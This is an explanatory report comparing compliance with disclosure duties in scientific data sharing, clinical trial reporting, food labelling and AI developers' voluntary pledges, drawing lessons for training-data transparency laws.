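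Data are much more often available when authors say they have already deposited them. Tedersoo's team found nearly all the data that papers said were in supplements, archives or other named sources. *Metabolomic datasets in COVID-19 research* reports that reviewers checked 114 papers that pointed readers to available data and found the data for 96 of them, or 84 per cent. The other 18 had broken links, the wrong dataset or nothing in the repository. In a 2017 study, Nuijten and colleagues could not find the data for 29 per cent of the articles in PLOS journals that promised them. These failure rates of 16 and 29 per cent are far below the 93 per cent in the BioMed Central audit. Authors who have already deposited their data have little left to do, and anyone can test a link on the day of publication.

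### Machine-learning code that is "coming soon"

Many machine learning papers promise to release the code behind their results and link to an online folder, but some of those folders are empty. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position: Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility*, downloaded papers from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. They used a language model to find the link to each paper's code and examine what was there.

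At the 2025 meeting of CVPR, a computer-vision conference, the language model identified code links in 1,962 of 2,871 papers. Of those links, 1,267, or 65 per cent, led to code for training or testing the model that the paper described. That share had been 68 per cent in both 2021 and 2024. Another 403 links led to nothing the team could download, and 292 led to folders without such code, some holding only a short introductory file.

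The 65 per cent figure is approximate. Some of the links were to other people's tools, which makes authors look less reliable than they are, but the language model also slightly overcounted papers with code, which has the opposite effect. The team add that folders still marked "code coming soon" after a year or more are easy to find, but do not say how many there are.

*Reproducibility in NLP* (2023) found a similar gap in language-processing research, using a checklist that authors fill in when they submit a paper. Authors reported linking to their code in 47.5 per cent of accepted papers. After estimating how often these answers were false, the study put the true share at about 32.8 per cent, which would make roughly three in ten of the claims untrue. Some authors may have counted a promise to release the code later as a yes.

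According to Hicsonmez and colleagues, reviewers sometimes look favourably on a paper because it promises code, and nobody is responsible for checking the link afterwards. Authors can therefore benefit from the promise before they disclose anything. Hicsonmez and colleagues propose that a reviewer open each link before the conference begins, and that the conference website list only the links that contain the expected code.

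## What happened when journals required data sharing

Unlike a stranger who emails to ask for data, a journal editor can make sharing a condition of accepting the paper. Editors are therefore well placed to make authors share, provided they insist before publication.

Few journals fully use their power to require data sharing. Some have no policy on data, and others only encourage authors to share. Stricter journals require authors to send their data after publication to anyone who asks, and the strictest require them to put the data online before the paper appears. *Reproducible and reusable research* (Vasilevsky, Minnier and colleagues, 2017) reviewed the policies of 318 biomedical journals and found that only about a fifth required data sharing.

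### A mandate at *Cognition*

On 1 March 2015, the psychology journal *Cognition* began requiring data sharing for new submissions. Researchers had to put their data in the paper's online supplement or in a repository before publication, in a form that others could reuse.

Hardwicke, Mathur and colleagues (2018), in *Data availability, reusability, and analytic reproducibility*, examined all 591 empirical articles that the journal *Cognition* published between March 2014 and March 2017. Of these, 417 were submitted before the journal required data sharing and 174 after. The proportion stating that their data were available rose from 25 to 78 per cent.

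The team then tried to download the data. They called a dataset reusable if the file opened, the data looked complete and a reader could understand them after a brief look. Of the 417 earlier articles, 23 (6 per cent) had reusable data, compared with 85 of the 174 later ones (49 per cent). About half of the articles under the mandate still lacked reusable data. The editors knew of no author who had asked for an exemption. Some links labelled as supplementary data led to other research materials.

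Part of the rise would probably have happened anyway, because psychologists were already sharing more. To isolate the mandate's effect, the team projected the trend from before March 2015 forward and measured how far later articles departed from it. Articles submitted just after the mandate were about 1.5 times as likely to have a statement as those submitted just before, and the trend then steepened. By the end of the period, nearly all articles had a statement, and about three-quarters of the datasets offered were reusable.

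This method cannot account for everything else that changed in March 2015. A new editor-in-chief arrived at the same time, and the mandate may have attracted authors who already liked sharing data and put off those who did not. Hardwicke and colleagues found that authors who regularly published in *Cognition* kept doing so, but these were the authors least likely to leave.

The researchers also tested whether the shared data could reproduce the published results. For each of 35 articles with reusable data, 30 of them submitted under the mandate, they recalculated the numbers in one fairly simple finding. All the numbers came within 10 per cent of the published ones for 22 articles, though 11 of these needed the authors' help. In the other 13, at least one number did not match or could not be calculated, even with help. The errors did not seem to undermine the articles' conclusions. The most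 common cause was a vague description of the analysis, which the data alone could not fix.

If the same proportions held for every article under the mandate, readers could have reproduced a simple finding from only about 15 per cent of them without contacting the authors. Results were also mixed at *Behavior Research Methods*, the other psychology journal with a comparable study. *Assessing computational reproducibility in Behavior Research Methods* found that what authors shared became more complete after the journal changed its policy, but the gain in reusability was small enough to be due to chance.

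### Mandates that depend on a request

Since February 2011, *Science* has required authors to provide their data and computer code to readers who ask after publication. Stodden and colleagues (2018) tested this policy on a random sample of 204 papers in *An empirical analysis of journal policy effectiveness for computational reproducibility*. They obtained data and code for 44 per cent of the papers. They judged 56 papers potentially reproducible, tried to reproduce 22 of these and succeeded with 21. From this they estimated that they could reproduce the findings of 26 per cent of the full sample.

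The 44 per cent at *Science* is far higher than the 6.8 per cent of BioMed Central authors who sent Gabelica's team the data they had offered. The two groups of authors differ in many ways, so the policy may not explain the whole gap. But even at one of the world's most prestigious journals, where sharing was a condition of publication, researchers who asked for the material got it less than half the time. Authors have already received the reward of publication when those requests arrive, so the condition works much like a promise to share on request.

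Two medical journals went further and made data sharing a condition of publishing trials. *The BMJ* required it for trials of drugs and devices from January 2013 and for trials of all treatments from July 2015. *PLOS Medicine* required it for all trials from March 2014. Naudet, Sakarovitch and colleagues (2018), in *Data sharing and reanalysis of randomized controlled trials in leading biomedical journals*, found 37 trials submitted under these policies and followed the instructions in each data availability statement. They expected more than 80 per cent of authors to share if the policies worked.

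The team obtained usable data for 17 trials, or 46 per cent. Because the sample was small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 62 per cent, still well below 80. One research group asked for £607 to prepare the data from two more trials, which the team declined to pay because other groups had shared for free. Another group was still discussing conditions for sharing data from one trial after seven months. Counting all three trials as successes raises the rate to 54 per cent.

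Of the remaining authors, seven never answered, two stopped answering after agreeing to share, and six refused. One of those who refused did not support the aims of the study, one cited an embargo, and two gave no specific reason. Nobody mentioned patients' privacy, the usual argument against data-sharing mandates in medicine. The team fully reproduced the main results of 14 of the 17 trials whose data were shared.

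Data were available for 9 of 16 trials in *PLOS Medicine* and 8 of 21 in *The BMJ*. The numbers are too small to rule out chance, but differences in the data sharing statements could also explain the gap. Nine *PLOS Medicine* statements explained how to retrieve the data, for example from an online platform. No *BMJ* statement did, and 17 told readers to email the authors. Two *BMJ* statements declared that no additional data were available, and one trial had no statement. An editor could have caught these three cases before publication by checking the papers against the journal's policy.

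The policy probably still improved data sharing at *The BMJ*. Rowhani-Farid and Barnett (2016), in *Has open data arrived at the British Medical Journal (BMJ)?*, sampled the journal's research articles from 2009 to 2015 and obtained data for only 7 of the 157 that did not already contain them. Most of the sampled articles were outside the mandate, so they are only a rough baseline for the trials.

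### Comparing journals with different rules

*Mandated data archiving greatly improves access to research data* (Vines et al., 2013) compared journals that required data archiving with journals that didn't. It covered only population genetics papers that used the same computer program, so they all had the same type of data to share. When a journal only recommended archiving, the data were online hardly more often than when it had no policy. When a journal required both archiving and a statement in the paper, the odds of finding the data online were almost 1,000 times as high as with no policy.

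A thousandfold rise in odds is a smaller change in probability than it sounds. If 5 per cent of papers in journals without a policy had data online, a thousandfold rise in the odds would bring that share to 98 per cent.

This comparison doesn't rule out that authors who want to share choose journals that require it. McGuinness and Sheppard (2021), in *A descriptive analysis of the data availability statements accompanying medRxiv preprints*, avoided much of this problem by following the same papers from preprint, a version that no journal has yet reviewed, to journal publication. The medRxiv website, where medical researchers often post preprints, requires a data availability statement. The same paper may later appear in a journal that mandates open data or in one that does not. McGuinness and Sheppard compared the preprint and journal statements for 151 papers. They counted data as open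 if the authors said the data were in the paper, its supplement or an unrestricted repository.

| Journal's policy | Papers | Open at preprint | Open at publication | Became open | Became closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandates open data | 57 | 33.3% | 61.4% | 16 | 0 |
| Does not mandate it | 94 | 20.2% | 22.3% | 10 | 8 |

A before-and-after study like the one at *Cognition* compares different papers by different authors in different years. If a mandate attracts authors who are already willing to share data, or if the whole field is becoming more open, sharing rises at the journal even if the mandate changes nobody's behaviour. McGuinness and Sheppard compared each paper's preprint with its published version, so the authors, data and findings were the same at both stages. The journals without a mandate show how much data availability statements tend to change between preprint and publication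 anyway.

The table also shows how much self-selection could mislead a study that compared the two groups of journals only at publication. The gap at that point was 39 percentage points, but 13 of those points already existed at the preprint stage, before any journal's policy applied, because authors who ended up in mandating journals were more open to begin with. Subtracting each group's starting point leaves a gain of about 26 points associated with a mandate.

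Some self-selection could remain. Authors who had already decided to release their data on publication might have been more likely to choose a journal that required it, and McGuinness and Sheppard counted preprints that promised future release as closed. Such cases are unlikely to have affected the result much, since only ten preprints with that promise had reached a journal. Six of those ten authors kept the promise, according to their published statements.

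A more serious limitation is that McGuinness and Sheppard classified what authors wrote about their data and did not check that the data were there. At *Cognition*, 38 per cent of the datasets declared available under the mandate were not reusable, so actual availability probably rose by less than the 26 points found for declared availability. In the mandating journals, 22 of the 57 papers still did not describe open data. Most of these pointed to a controlled-access archive or cited legal restrictions, but some only offered data on request or described the data too vaguely for readers to find them.

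### Two studies of badges

Some journals reward data sharing instead of requiring it. From January 2014, *Psychological Science* offered a badge, a small symbol printed at the top of the article, to authors who put their data in an open repository. Authors applied after their paper was accepted and gave the editors evidence that they qualified.

*Badges to Acknowledge Open Practices* (Kidwell, Lazarević and colleagues, 2016) compared *Psychological Science* with four other psychology journals that had no badges, using 2,478 articles from 2012 to May 2015. Before the badges, 2.5 per cent of *Psychological Science* articles reported open data. The share averaged 22.8 per cent afterwards and reached 39.4 per cent in the first half of 2015. In the other four journals it stayed at 2 to 3 per cent.

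A later randomised trial, *Did awarding badges increase data sharing in BMJ Open?* (Rowhani-Farid, Aldcroft and Barnett, 2020), had a very different result. It recruited authors who had submitted papers to the medical journal *BMJ Open*. All received an email about data sharing, and a randomly chosen half were also offered a badge. Two of the 57 papers in the badge group had openly shared data, as did two of the 54 in the control group.

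The trial was smaller than planned, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. Two of the 57 authors offered a badge shared their data, so the true rate could be as high as about 12 per cent. But the trial could hardly have missed an effect like the one at *Psychological Science*, because at a rate of 39 per cent, about 22 of the 57 would have shared their data.

One reason for the difference is that *Psychological Science* made four other changes in 2014, the year it introduced badges. *Badges for sharing data and code at Biostatistics* attributes this criticism to Hilda Bastian. Comparing the journal with four others that made none of these changes cannot separate their effects from the effect of the badges. Random assignment at *BMJ Open* avoids this problem because both groups dealt with the same journal under the same policies.

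*Psychological Science* also displayed its badges on articles and on its website, and promoted them in weekly emails, whereas the *BMJ Open* authors received a single message. Brian Nosek, a co-author of the earlier study, told the trial's investigators that badges need a strong signal from the journal. If badges work by changing what a whole field regards as normal, a trial that assigns them to individual authors will miss most of the effect.

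The field of research also matters. Medical researchers have to protect patients' privacy, and psychologists were already debating the reliability of their field's results. In both arms of the trial, 56 per cent of authors offered their data on request, which requires no work at the time of publication.

The trial is therefore the better evidence on whether offering a badge persuades an individual author to share data, and it gives little reason to think it does. Kidwell and colleagues' study is evidence that a journal can raise sharing sharply when it changes several things at once and promotes them, but it does not show how much the badges contributed. The rise may also not have lasted, since Rowhani-Farid and colleagues cite a 2017 study that found it had stopped by 2016.

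### The evidence across medicine

In *Prevalence and predictors of data and code sharing* (2023), Hamilton, Hong and colleagues combined 105 studies covering more than 2.1 million articles in 31 medical specialties. They distinguished between declared and actual availability of data and code, and removed duplicates using the article-by-article records they obtained for most of the studies.

Among medical articles published between 2016 and 2021, an estimated 8 per cent declared that their data were publicly available, and 2 per cent had data that a checker could obtain. For computer code, both figures were below half a per cent. The estimated share of articles declaring public data rose from 4 per cent in 2014 to 9 per cent in 2020, but Hamilton and colleagues found no clear rise in actual availability.

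Depending on the study, private requests obtained data in 0 to 37 per cent of cases and code in 0 to 23 per cent. Authors who had declared their data available on request supplied them in 0 to 100 per cent of cases, a range too wide to show how often a typical author complies.

The review also grouped articles by their journal's policy. The ranges in brackets show how uncertain the estimates of actual availability are.

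| Journal's policy | Declared public data | Actual public data |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | 17% | 4% (0 to 95%) |
| Encourages sharing | 17% | 8% (0 to 48%) |
| Mandates sharing | 65% | 33% (5 to 69%) |

Encouraging data sharing made no difference to how often articles declared their data available, and little or no difference to how often the data were actually shared. Under mandates, both rates were far higher, but only about half as many articles had obtainable data as declared it. The two columns come from partly different studies, so that ratio is approximate. For journals that require authors to share data on request, an estimated 21 per cent of requests succeeded, which is lower than the rate for mandated public sharing and just as uncertain.

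Actual sharing varied widely around the average for mandates, from 0 to 100 per cent across journals with a mandatory policy. The median was 40 per cent, and the middle half of journals fell between 20 and 60. Some of the extremes may come from journals with only a few articles in the data, but the range in the middle half is still large for journals with nominally the same rule.

Hamilton and colleagues rated only 8 of the 105 studies as having a low risk of bias. They could not assess the mandates of research funders or universities, because no study in the review had examined compliance with them.

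Medical journals have also tried requiring only a statement about data sharing. In 2016 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many journals follow, proposed that trial authors publish anonymised patient data within six months of their results. After researchers objected, the committee settled in 2017 for requiring a data sharing plan, which can say that the authors will not share. *Evaluation of data sharing* looked at trials covered by this rule and found that most authors promised data but almost none had made them openly available.

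Bergeat, Lombard and colleagues (2022), in *Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals*, compared 65 surgical trials from before the new data-sharing rule with 65 from after it and found no association between the rule and sharing. Hamilton and colleagues record that requests in that study produced data for 4 of the 130 trials.

### Why some mandates work better than others

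The type of data explains part of the variation. In Hamilton and colleagues' review, researchers who used genetic sequences shared them in 46 per cent of articles when the journal had no policy and in 67 per cent when it required sharing. Geneticists have long used public databases built for sequences. Medical researchers who studied people were 56 per cent less likely to share data than those who did not. A journal that publishes mostly genetics could therefore have high compliance without enforcing its policy.

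The timing of the requirement also matters. Authors who must deposit data before publication still want something from the journal, but those who only have to share on request have nothing left to gain by the time a request arrives. The results at *Science* and *The BMJ* are roughly what this would predict.

But even a mandate to deposit data needs someone to check compliance. Hardwicke and colleagues concluded that *Cognition* was not enforcing its policy consistently. Of the articles under the policy, 22 per cent did not even state that data were available, which an editor could have noticed without opening a data file. At *Psychological Science*, researchers' claims to have posted their data were much more reliable when the editors had also awarded a badge for open data.

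| Articles that reported data on a website or in a repository | Number | Data actually available | Data complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four journals without badges | 37 | 41% | 16% |
| *Psychological Science*, no badge earned | 18 | 78% | 39% |
| *Psychological Science*, badge earned | 46 | 100% | 83% |

All 46 datasets with a badge were where their authors said they were, which no other group of authors in these studies achieved. The editors' checks can't fully explain this result, because they were simple and authors who applied for a badge were probably more careful than those who didn't. The written criteria for a badge may also have helped by making clear exactly what to deposit.

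A check of this kind does not establish that the data support the paper. Hardwicke, Bohn and colleagues (2021), in *Analytic reproducibility in articles receiving open data badges*, tried to reproduce results from 25 articles with badges. According to *Incentivising research data sharing*, a review of such schemes, the team could reproduce the selected numbers for nine articles unaided and for six more with the authors' help. The total of 60 per cent was close to the 63 per cent at *Cognition*.

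Somebody has to rerun the analysis before publication to catch these problems. Hardwicke and colleagues' study of *Cognition* cites an example from the *Quarterly Journal of Political Science*, where Eubank checked 24 articles before they appeared and could reproduce only four without the authors' help. Errors are probably at least as common at journals that do not check. Before publication, an author has a strong incentive to correct a file or explain a missing step, because publication depends on it. Pellam Labs, the fictional AI developer, would have the same incentive if it could not get a contract until an official had read its disclosure.

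None of these studies randomly assigned which journals would check, so the importance of checking is an inference. Differences in checking fit the results better than differences in policy wording do, since journals with equally firm wording had very different rates of sharing.

Checking that data exist takes little time. *Assessing data availability and research reproducibility in hydrology and water resources* reports that reviewers typically took 5 to 14 minutes per article to find out whether the data, code and instructions were available, and 25 to 86 minutes to reproduce an article's results. At those rates, checking availability for the 174 articles under the *Cognition* mandate would have taken at most about 41 hours, and fully reproducing their results would have taken between 73 and 249 hours.

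Someone still has to put in those hours, and editors and reviewers already have plenty to do. McGuinness and Sheppard suggest giving one editor or reviewer the sole job of examining the data and code, and of judging the authors' reasons when data or code is missing. *Cognition* published more articles per year after its mandate than before it, though journals may worry that a mandate will lead authors to submit their papers elsewhere.

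## How drug and food companies met disclosure duties

A disclosure can reduce a drug or food company's sales, help a rival or give somebody grounds to sue. This makes these companies more like AI developers than the scientists who ignored emails about their data were, since those scientists were mostly not protecting a business. Drug makers have made a voluntary pledge to share data and have a legal duty to publish trial results. Food makers must print nutrition facts on their packaging, and US officials have occasionally had the food tested in a laboratory to check them.

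### The drug industry's pledge to share trial data

In 2013 two trade associations, PhRMA in the United States and EFPIA in Europe, agreed on principles for sharing clinical trial data. From January 2014 their members pledged to give qualified researchers, on request, the records of individual patients with identifying details removed. The pledge covered approved medicines and their approved uses, and set no time limit.

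Hopkins, Rowland and Sorich (2018), in *Data sharing from pharmaceutical industry sponsored clinical studies*, examined how many trials were open to requests for their data. They took 61 company-sponsored trials published in ten leading medical journals in the second half of 2015. In August 2017, they looked for each company's data-sharing policy and checked whether it covered the trial. They did not request any data.

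| What the team found out | Trials |
|---|---|
| Trial open to requests | 9 |
| Company did not share patient records | 15 |
| Company was still following up patients | 5 |
| Medicine lacked US or EU approval, or an application was pending | 5 |
| Company had stopped developing the medicine | 1 |
| Company wanted a full research proposal before answering | 4 |
| No answer within three months | 22 |

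Of the 61 trials, 15 per cent were open to requests for data, or 18 per cent counting two that companies confirmed after the three months. But 32 of the trials, or 52 per cent, had a sponsor with a public policy on sharing data. An auditor who counted only policies would have made the industry look more than three times as open as it was.

Not all of the other 85 per cent were broken promises, because about half the trials came from companies outside the two associations. Members had sponsored 30 of the 61 trials, including all nine open ones, so the rate was 30 per cent for members and zero for everybody else. Among the companies, 94 per cent of members had a public policy, compared with 5 per cent of non-members. The pledge may explain some of the difference, but non-members were often smaller, and a system for handling data requests is expensive to set up.

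Members could also refuse some requests without breaking the pledge, since it did not cover unapproved medicines. Many companies had narrower policies that withheld data until a drug was approved in both the United States and the European Union, even if doctors in one of them were already prescribing it.

Other policies opened the data only after the trial had ended, often one or two years later. This excluded many cancer trials, because researchers commonly publish once they know whether a drug delays tumour growth, then follow the same patients for years to see whether they live longer. Two years after publication, 62 per cent of the cancer trials in the sample had still not reached their completion date. A company could therefore win approval based on a published result and keep the data behind it closed for years without breaking its pledge, which had no deadline. Similarly, an AI developer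 that promised to describe its training data "once training is complete" could withhold the description for as long as it kept updating the model.

Researchers could get data from the nine open trials only if a review board accepted their proposal, and Hopkins and colleagues did not test how often that happened. They also saw little sign of progress. A 2015 study of 60 large heart-drug trials from the 20 biggest companies had likewise found nine (15 per cent) open to requests. The two samples differ, so the identical rate is partly a coincidence, but it suggests that the pledge was not rapidly changing the industry.

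### The legal duty to post trial results

The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act, a 2007 US law, requires the sponsors of certain trials (the companies, universities or agencies in charge) to post tables of results on a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov. They must do so within a year of last measuring the trial's main outcome. These tables reveal much less than patient records do, so companies give up less by complying with the law than by keeping the PhRMA and EFPIA pledge to share those records.

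For ten years people disagreed about which trials the law covered. A rule that took effect in January 2017 settled most of the disagreement. It also allowed the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day for each late trial. The first results under the rule came due in January 2018.

For *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020), DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre downloaded the whole register in September 2019 and found 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had posted results on time for 40.9 per cent of these trials and on time or late for 63.8 per cent, leaving 1,523 with no results. Two earlier studies had found lower rates, of 22 and 38 per cent, but they included some trials that the law did not cover.

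After allowing for other differences, companies' odds of reporting a trial on time were about three times those of universities and hospitals. The US government did worst, reporting 31.4 per cent of its own trials on time. Experience made the largest difference. The odds of reporting on time were nearly 12 times as high for sponsors with the most registered trials as for those with the fewest. If the least experienced sponsors reported 10 per cent of their trials on time, for example, odds 12 times as high would mean 57 per cent for the most experienced.

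Companies posted many of their results just before the deadline, but once a trial was overdue, they were more likely than other sponsors to leave it unreported. This could mean that companies tend to miss deadlines on purpose, whereas universities miss them through disorganisation and catch up later. DeVito and colleagues did not compare favourable and unfavourable results, so their data cannot show whether this explanation is right.

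At $10,000 a day, the fine for a trial that is a year late is $3.65 million. But by early 2020 the team could find no record of any FDA enforcement action under the rule. They estimated that strict enforcement could have brought in more than $4 billion. An FDA analyst had told them in May 2018 that "the agency's goal is to achieve voluntary compliance with the law". The share of trials reported on time stopped rising two months later.

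The pattern was similar in Europe, where EU rules require sponsors to post results on a European register within 12 months of a trial's completion. Goldacre, DeVito and Heneghan found 49.5 per cent compliance in 2018, with companies and experienced sponsors again complying more often than others.

Even a law without fines seems to increase reporting. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* covers trials from a group almost entirely outside the US reporting duty. In October 2020, about 90 per cent of the trials that were more than 395 days past completion had no results on the register. The gap between the 10 per cent posted there and the 64 per cent under the US law is large, though it overstates the law's effect, because British universities could publish elsewhere and experienced companies backed many of the American trials.

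### What regulators and public trackers did next

The FDA began to press sponsors with overdue trial results in 2026. On 30 March it sent messages to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials that appeared to lack the required results or had not finished the register's quality check. In an internal analysis, the FDA (2026) found no results for 29.6 per cent of the trials that the law very probably covered. FDA commissioner Marty Makary accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results.

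The messages asked for voluntary compliance, in much the same terms the agency's analyst had used eight years earlier. The FDA can next warn a sponsor that a formal notice may follow, and then issue the notice, as it has with some sponsors. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data reporting* (Russo, 2026) reported that the most recent letters went to Duchesnay and Addex in October.

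| Trials | Duty to post results | Posted |
|---|---|---|
| US register, September 2019 (DeVito and colleagues) | US law | 64%, of which 41% on time |
| US register, 2026 (FDA) | US law | 70% |
| EU register, 2018 (Goldacre, DeVito and Heneghan) | EU rules | 49.5% |
| UK universities on the US register, October 2020 | Almost none | About 10% |

The rise from 64 to 70 per cent over more than six years is small, and some of it may come from counting different trials. A federal court ruled in February 2020 that the disclosure duty also applied to trials from 2007 to 2017, which the earlier study had not fully covered.

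Campaigners had meanwhile tried publicity. Goldacre's *How to Get All Trials Reported* (2015) argued for public audits of who was withholding results. DeVito and colleagues then built a website that lists every overdue trial with its sponsor's name, ranks the sponsors and estimates the fines the government could have imposed. The site, now called *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?* and run by the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science, was still receiving new data in November 2026. The institute says it tracks compliance because the FDA does not do so publicly.

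The website's effect is uncertain. The on-time reporting rate stayed flat from July 2018 to September 2019, even though anyone could look up late sponsors, so publicity did not produce a quick improvement. But the rate might have fallen without the website, and the study had no comparison group of unlisted sponsors. The website shows that a small university team can monitor thousands of legal duties, provided the register identifies which results are due.

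Companies seem to do better when the FDA asks for a specific study of a specific drug. The agency often asks when it approves a medicine, and some companies agree to further studies voluntarily. RAPS's *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* (2026) reports that companies completed these studies for nearly nine in ten drugs that had them, and published most of the results. Hilzenrath (2026), in *The FDA requires follow-up studies for drugs and devices*, found hundreds of such studies behind schedule. Both findings can be true if companies usually finish, but late. A company that will need the FDA's approval for its next medicine has some reason to finish, and the agency knows which study it is waiting for.

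### Food labels that officials rarely test

Congress made the Nutrition Facts panel compulsory in 1990. Almost every packaged food in American shops now has one, so the interesting question is whether the panels are accurate.

In the debate over AI, Shen and colleagues write that 48 per cent of products in a 1994 sample misrepresented their vitamin A and C content, and that the FDA won only two court injunctions for misleading food labels from 1998 to 2008. For both figures they cite a 2015 article in which Lisa Heinzerling, a law professor at Georgetown University, argues that American food law is much weaker than it looks.

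*Food Labeling* (2008) gives the same figures with more context. In this report, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, says that the FDA tested 300 randomly chosen products in 1994 and another 300 in 1996 to see whether the amount of each nutrient was within the range the rules allow. A food may contain up to 20 per cent more calories, fat or sugar than its label declares. A naturally occurring vitamin may fall up to 20 per cent short of the declared amount, but an added vitamin may not fall short at all.

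| Nutrient | Outside the allowed range, 1994 | Outside the allowed range, 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Vitamin A | 48% | 47% |
| Vitamin C | 48% | 12% |
| Iron | 32% | 31% |
| All nutrients together | 13% | 9% |

The 48 per cent figure is correct but covers only the two worst results of 1994. Across all nutrients, 87 per cent of values were within range in 1994 and 91 per cent in 1996. The labels therefore look much more reliable, although a panel of a dozen values would still have had one or two wrong on average in 1994. Vitamin C improved sharply over the two years while vitamin A did not, so a figure for one nutrient in one year is a poor summary of the scheme.

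By 2008 the FDA had done no random testing of food labels since the 1990s, so it published no representative figure for the later years that GAO examined. It had no plans to resume because, it said, it lacked the resources. From 2000 to 2006 it tested 1,651 products, or about 236 a year, and found violations in 24 per cent. That rate is a poor guide to food in general, because investigators often picked products with obvious faults, such as a candy bar whose label listed no fat or sugar. The agency could not supply results for 2007 because the person who analysed them had retired.

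Inspectors also look at labels when they visit factories, and FDA guidance tells them to review at least three each time. In 2007 they visited about 14,600 of more than 65,000 American food firms, and 96 firms abroad. But they cannot tell how much iron is in a cereal by reading its label. GAO's *Nutrition Labeling* (1994) made the same point when nutrition panels were new, and warned that the FDA and the Department of Agriculture would check few labels in a laboratory.

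The enforcement record is thin. In the ten years to 2007, courts issued two injunctions over labelling and seized 21 products over their labels at the FDA's request. In the last six of those years, the agency sent 463 warning letters that mentioned labelling and turned away about 2,500 imported product lines a year for reasons that included labelling. One of the injunctions, issued nearly three years after a warning letter, was against Natural Ovens Bakery, which the FDA said had failed to comply with its regulations for 20 years. GAO found that the agency did not track whether companies corrected their labels after it complained.

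Competitors can enforce the law when officials do not. As Shen and colleagues explain, American law lets a company sue a competitor over deceptive claims, and the juice maker POM Wonderful sued Coca-Cola over a drink sold as containing pomegranate. The Federal Trade Commission was meanwhile investigating POM's own health claims. Shoppers have no equivalent right under federal law, but Heinzerling would give them one, according to The Regulatory Review's *Bringing Transparency Back to U.S. Food Law* (2015).

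A label can also mislead while following every rule. Heinzerling points out that a company may declare zero trans fat, a type of fat linked to heart disease, if a serving contains 0.5 grams or less. Someone who eats five servings with 0.4 grams each has eaten 2 grams of trans fat from food legally labeled as having zero. The FDA defends the threshold by arguing that smaller amounts are hard to detect.

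In an earlier version of *The Varieties and Limits of Transparency in U.S. Food Law*, Heinzerling (2014) blamed "lopsided participation by food producers" for distortions in the rules on what labels must disclose. A disclosure law can therefore fail without any company breaking it, if the companies it covers had the most influence over its wording. She doubted that more disclosure rules would help, since the same pressures would shape them.

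### How closely these companies resemble AI developers

Drug makers resemble AI developers more closely than food companies do. They are large, guard commercial secrets, and may withhold the facts that would hurt them most. Larger and more experienced trial sponsors tended to comply better, and most of the AI developers that signed the White House and Seoul pledges are large companies with lawyers to track their obligations. If they behave like the biggest trial sponsors, most will file what a law requires, though often late if nobody imposes fines.

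Trial sponsors, however, have more difficulty hiding missing results. They must register each trial, and they are legally responsible for keeping its entry accurate, including the completion date that sets the reporting deadline. Anyone can therefore work out which results are missing, and a sponsor gains nothing by letting its entry go out of date. AI developers keep no such public register of datasets. Outsiders would notice if the fictional Pellam Labs released a model with no account of its training data, but they probably would not notice if it published an account that left out one large collection of pirated books.

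Trial results and training data also differ in the form of their disclosure. A trial has a stated main outcome, and the register provides a fixed table for it and has staff check the entry before posting it. Earlier research cited by DeVito and colleagues found that posted results were generally of high quality and in many respects more complete than journal articles about the same trials. So the main problem with trial results is that sponsors do not file them. A developer can file a training data disclosure on time and reveal almost nothing, because a vague sentence leaves no empty table cell for a reviewer to notice.

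AI developers also have more to lose than drug companies from disclosing specifics, since a bad trial result can ruin one medicine, but a copyright claim over training data could affect every product built from that data.

Food labels look more like the short summaries that AI laws require, but they are much easier to check. Anyone, including a rival considering a lawsuit, can buy a box of cereal and pay a laboratory to measure the iron, which gives a company some reason to be accurate even if the FDA never tests its food. No laboratory can test a finished AI model and produce a full list of its training data. Food makers also rarely have anything to fear from printing the true amount of iron. The 87 to 91 per cent accuracy of food labels in the 1990s is therefore best read as an optimistic upper limit on how accurate unchecked statements about training data are likely to be.

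## How AI developers score against their voluntary pledges

Two teams have scored most of the large AI developers by checking what each company has published against a fixed list of questions. Wang and colleagues scored companies on their 2023 pledges to the White House, which do not mention training data. A group centred on Stanford University scores companies on how much they disclose about their models, including their training data, whether or not they promised to disclose it. OpenAI came first of 16 companies on the White House pledges, but on the Stanford group's scorecard it earned one of the 17 points for describing where its training data came from and what the data contained.

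### From a pledge to a list of questions

The sixth White House commitment, on public reporting, contains several promises. A company might keep some and break others, so Wang and colleagues split the commitment into seven yes-or-no questions, which they call indicators. On one of these, a company earns the point only if its adversarial testing results are public, because the companies had promised to publish them.

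Amazon wrote in its technical report on the Nova models that people and software had tested them, both inside and outside the company, but it gave no results, so it scored zero. Anthropic published results for Claude 3.5 and earned the point. The question distinguishes companies that publish their findings from those that report only that they ran tests, a common way of half-keeping a promise. The drawback of yes-or-no marking is that Amazon scored the same as if it had not described its tests at all.

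Scoring the 16 companies on 30 questions drawn from the eight commitments gave 480 marks. Two researchers marked each answer separately and had to give a source and a quotation for every mark. They agreed on 76 per cent of the marks, and the whole team settled the rest. That agreement is only moderate. Companies earned about half the points, so two people marking at random would have agreed about half the time.

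Much of the disagreement arose because the pledges were vague. For example, the companies had promised to work on "protecting children" without defining what that required. The team gave the point for any constructive step, even if the company also did things that worked against the goal, so a vague pledge was easier to score on than a precise one.

### Scores on the White House pledges

Companies scored 53 per cent on average, based on evidence they had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored 83 per cent, Anthropic 80, Google 77 and Microsoft 73. Apple came last with 13 per cent, though it had signed only in July 2024, five months before the cut-off.

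The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45 per cent. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest developers. Large, experienced sponsors of drug trials also complied better than small ones. But the scores do not show that the pledge changed anyone's behaviour, because a company earned the same points if it would have published the documents anyway.

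Companies scored 64 per cent on public reporting, and the marks for its seven questions differ widely.

| What companies promised to report | Companies that did so, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | 16 |
| Inappropriate uses | 15 |
| Limitations | 12 |
| Appropriate uses | 12 |
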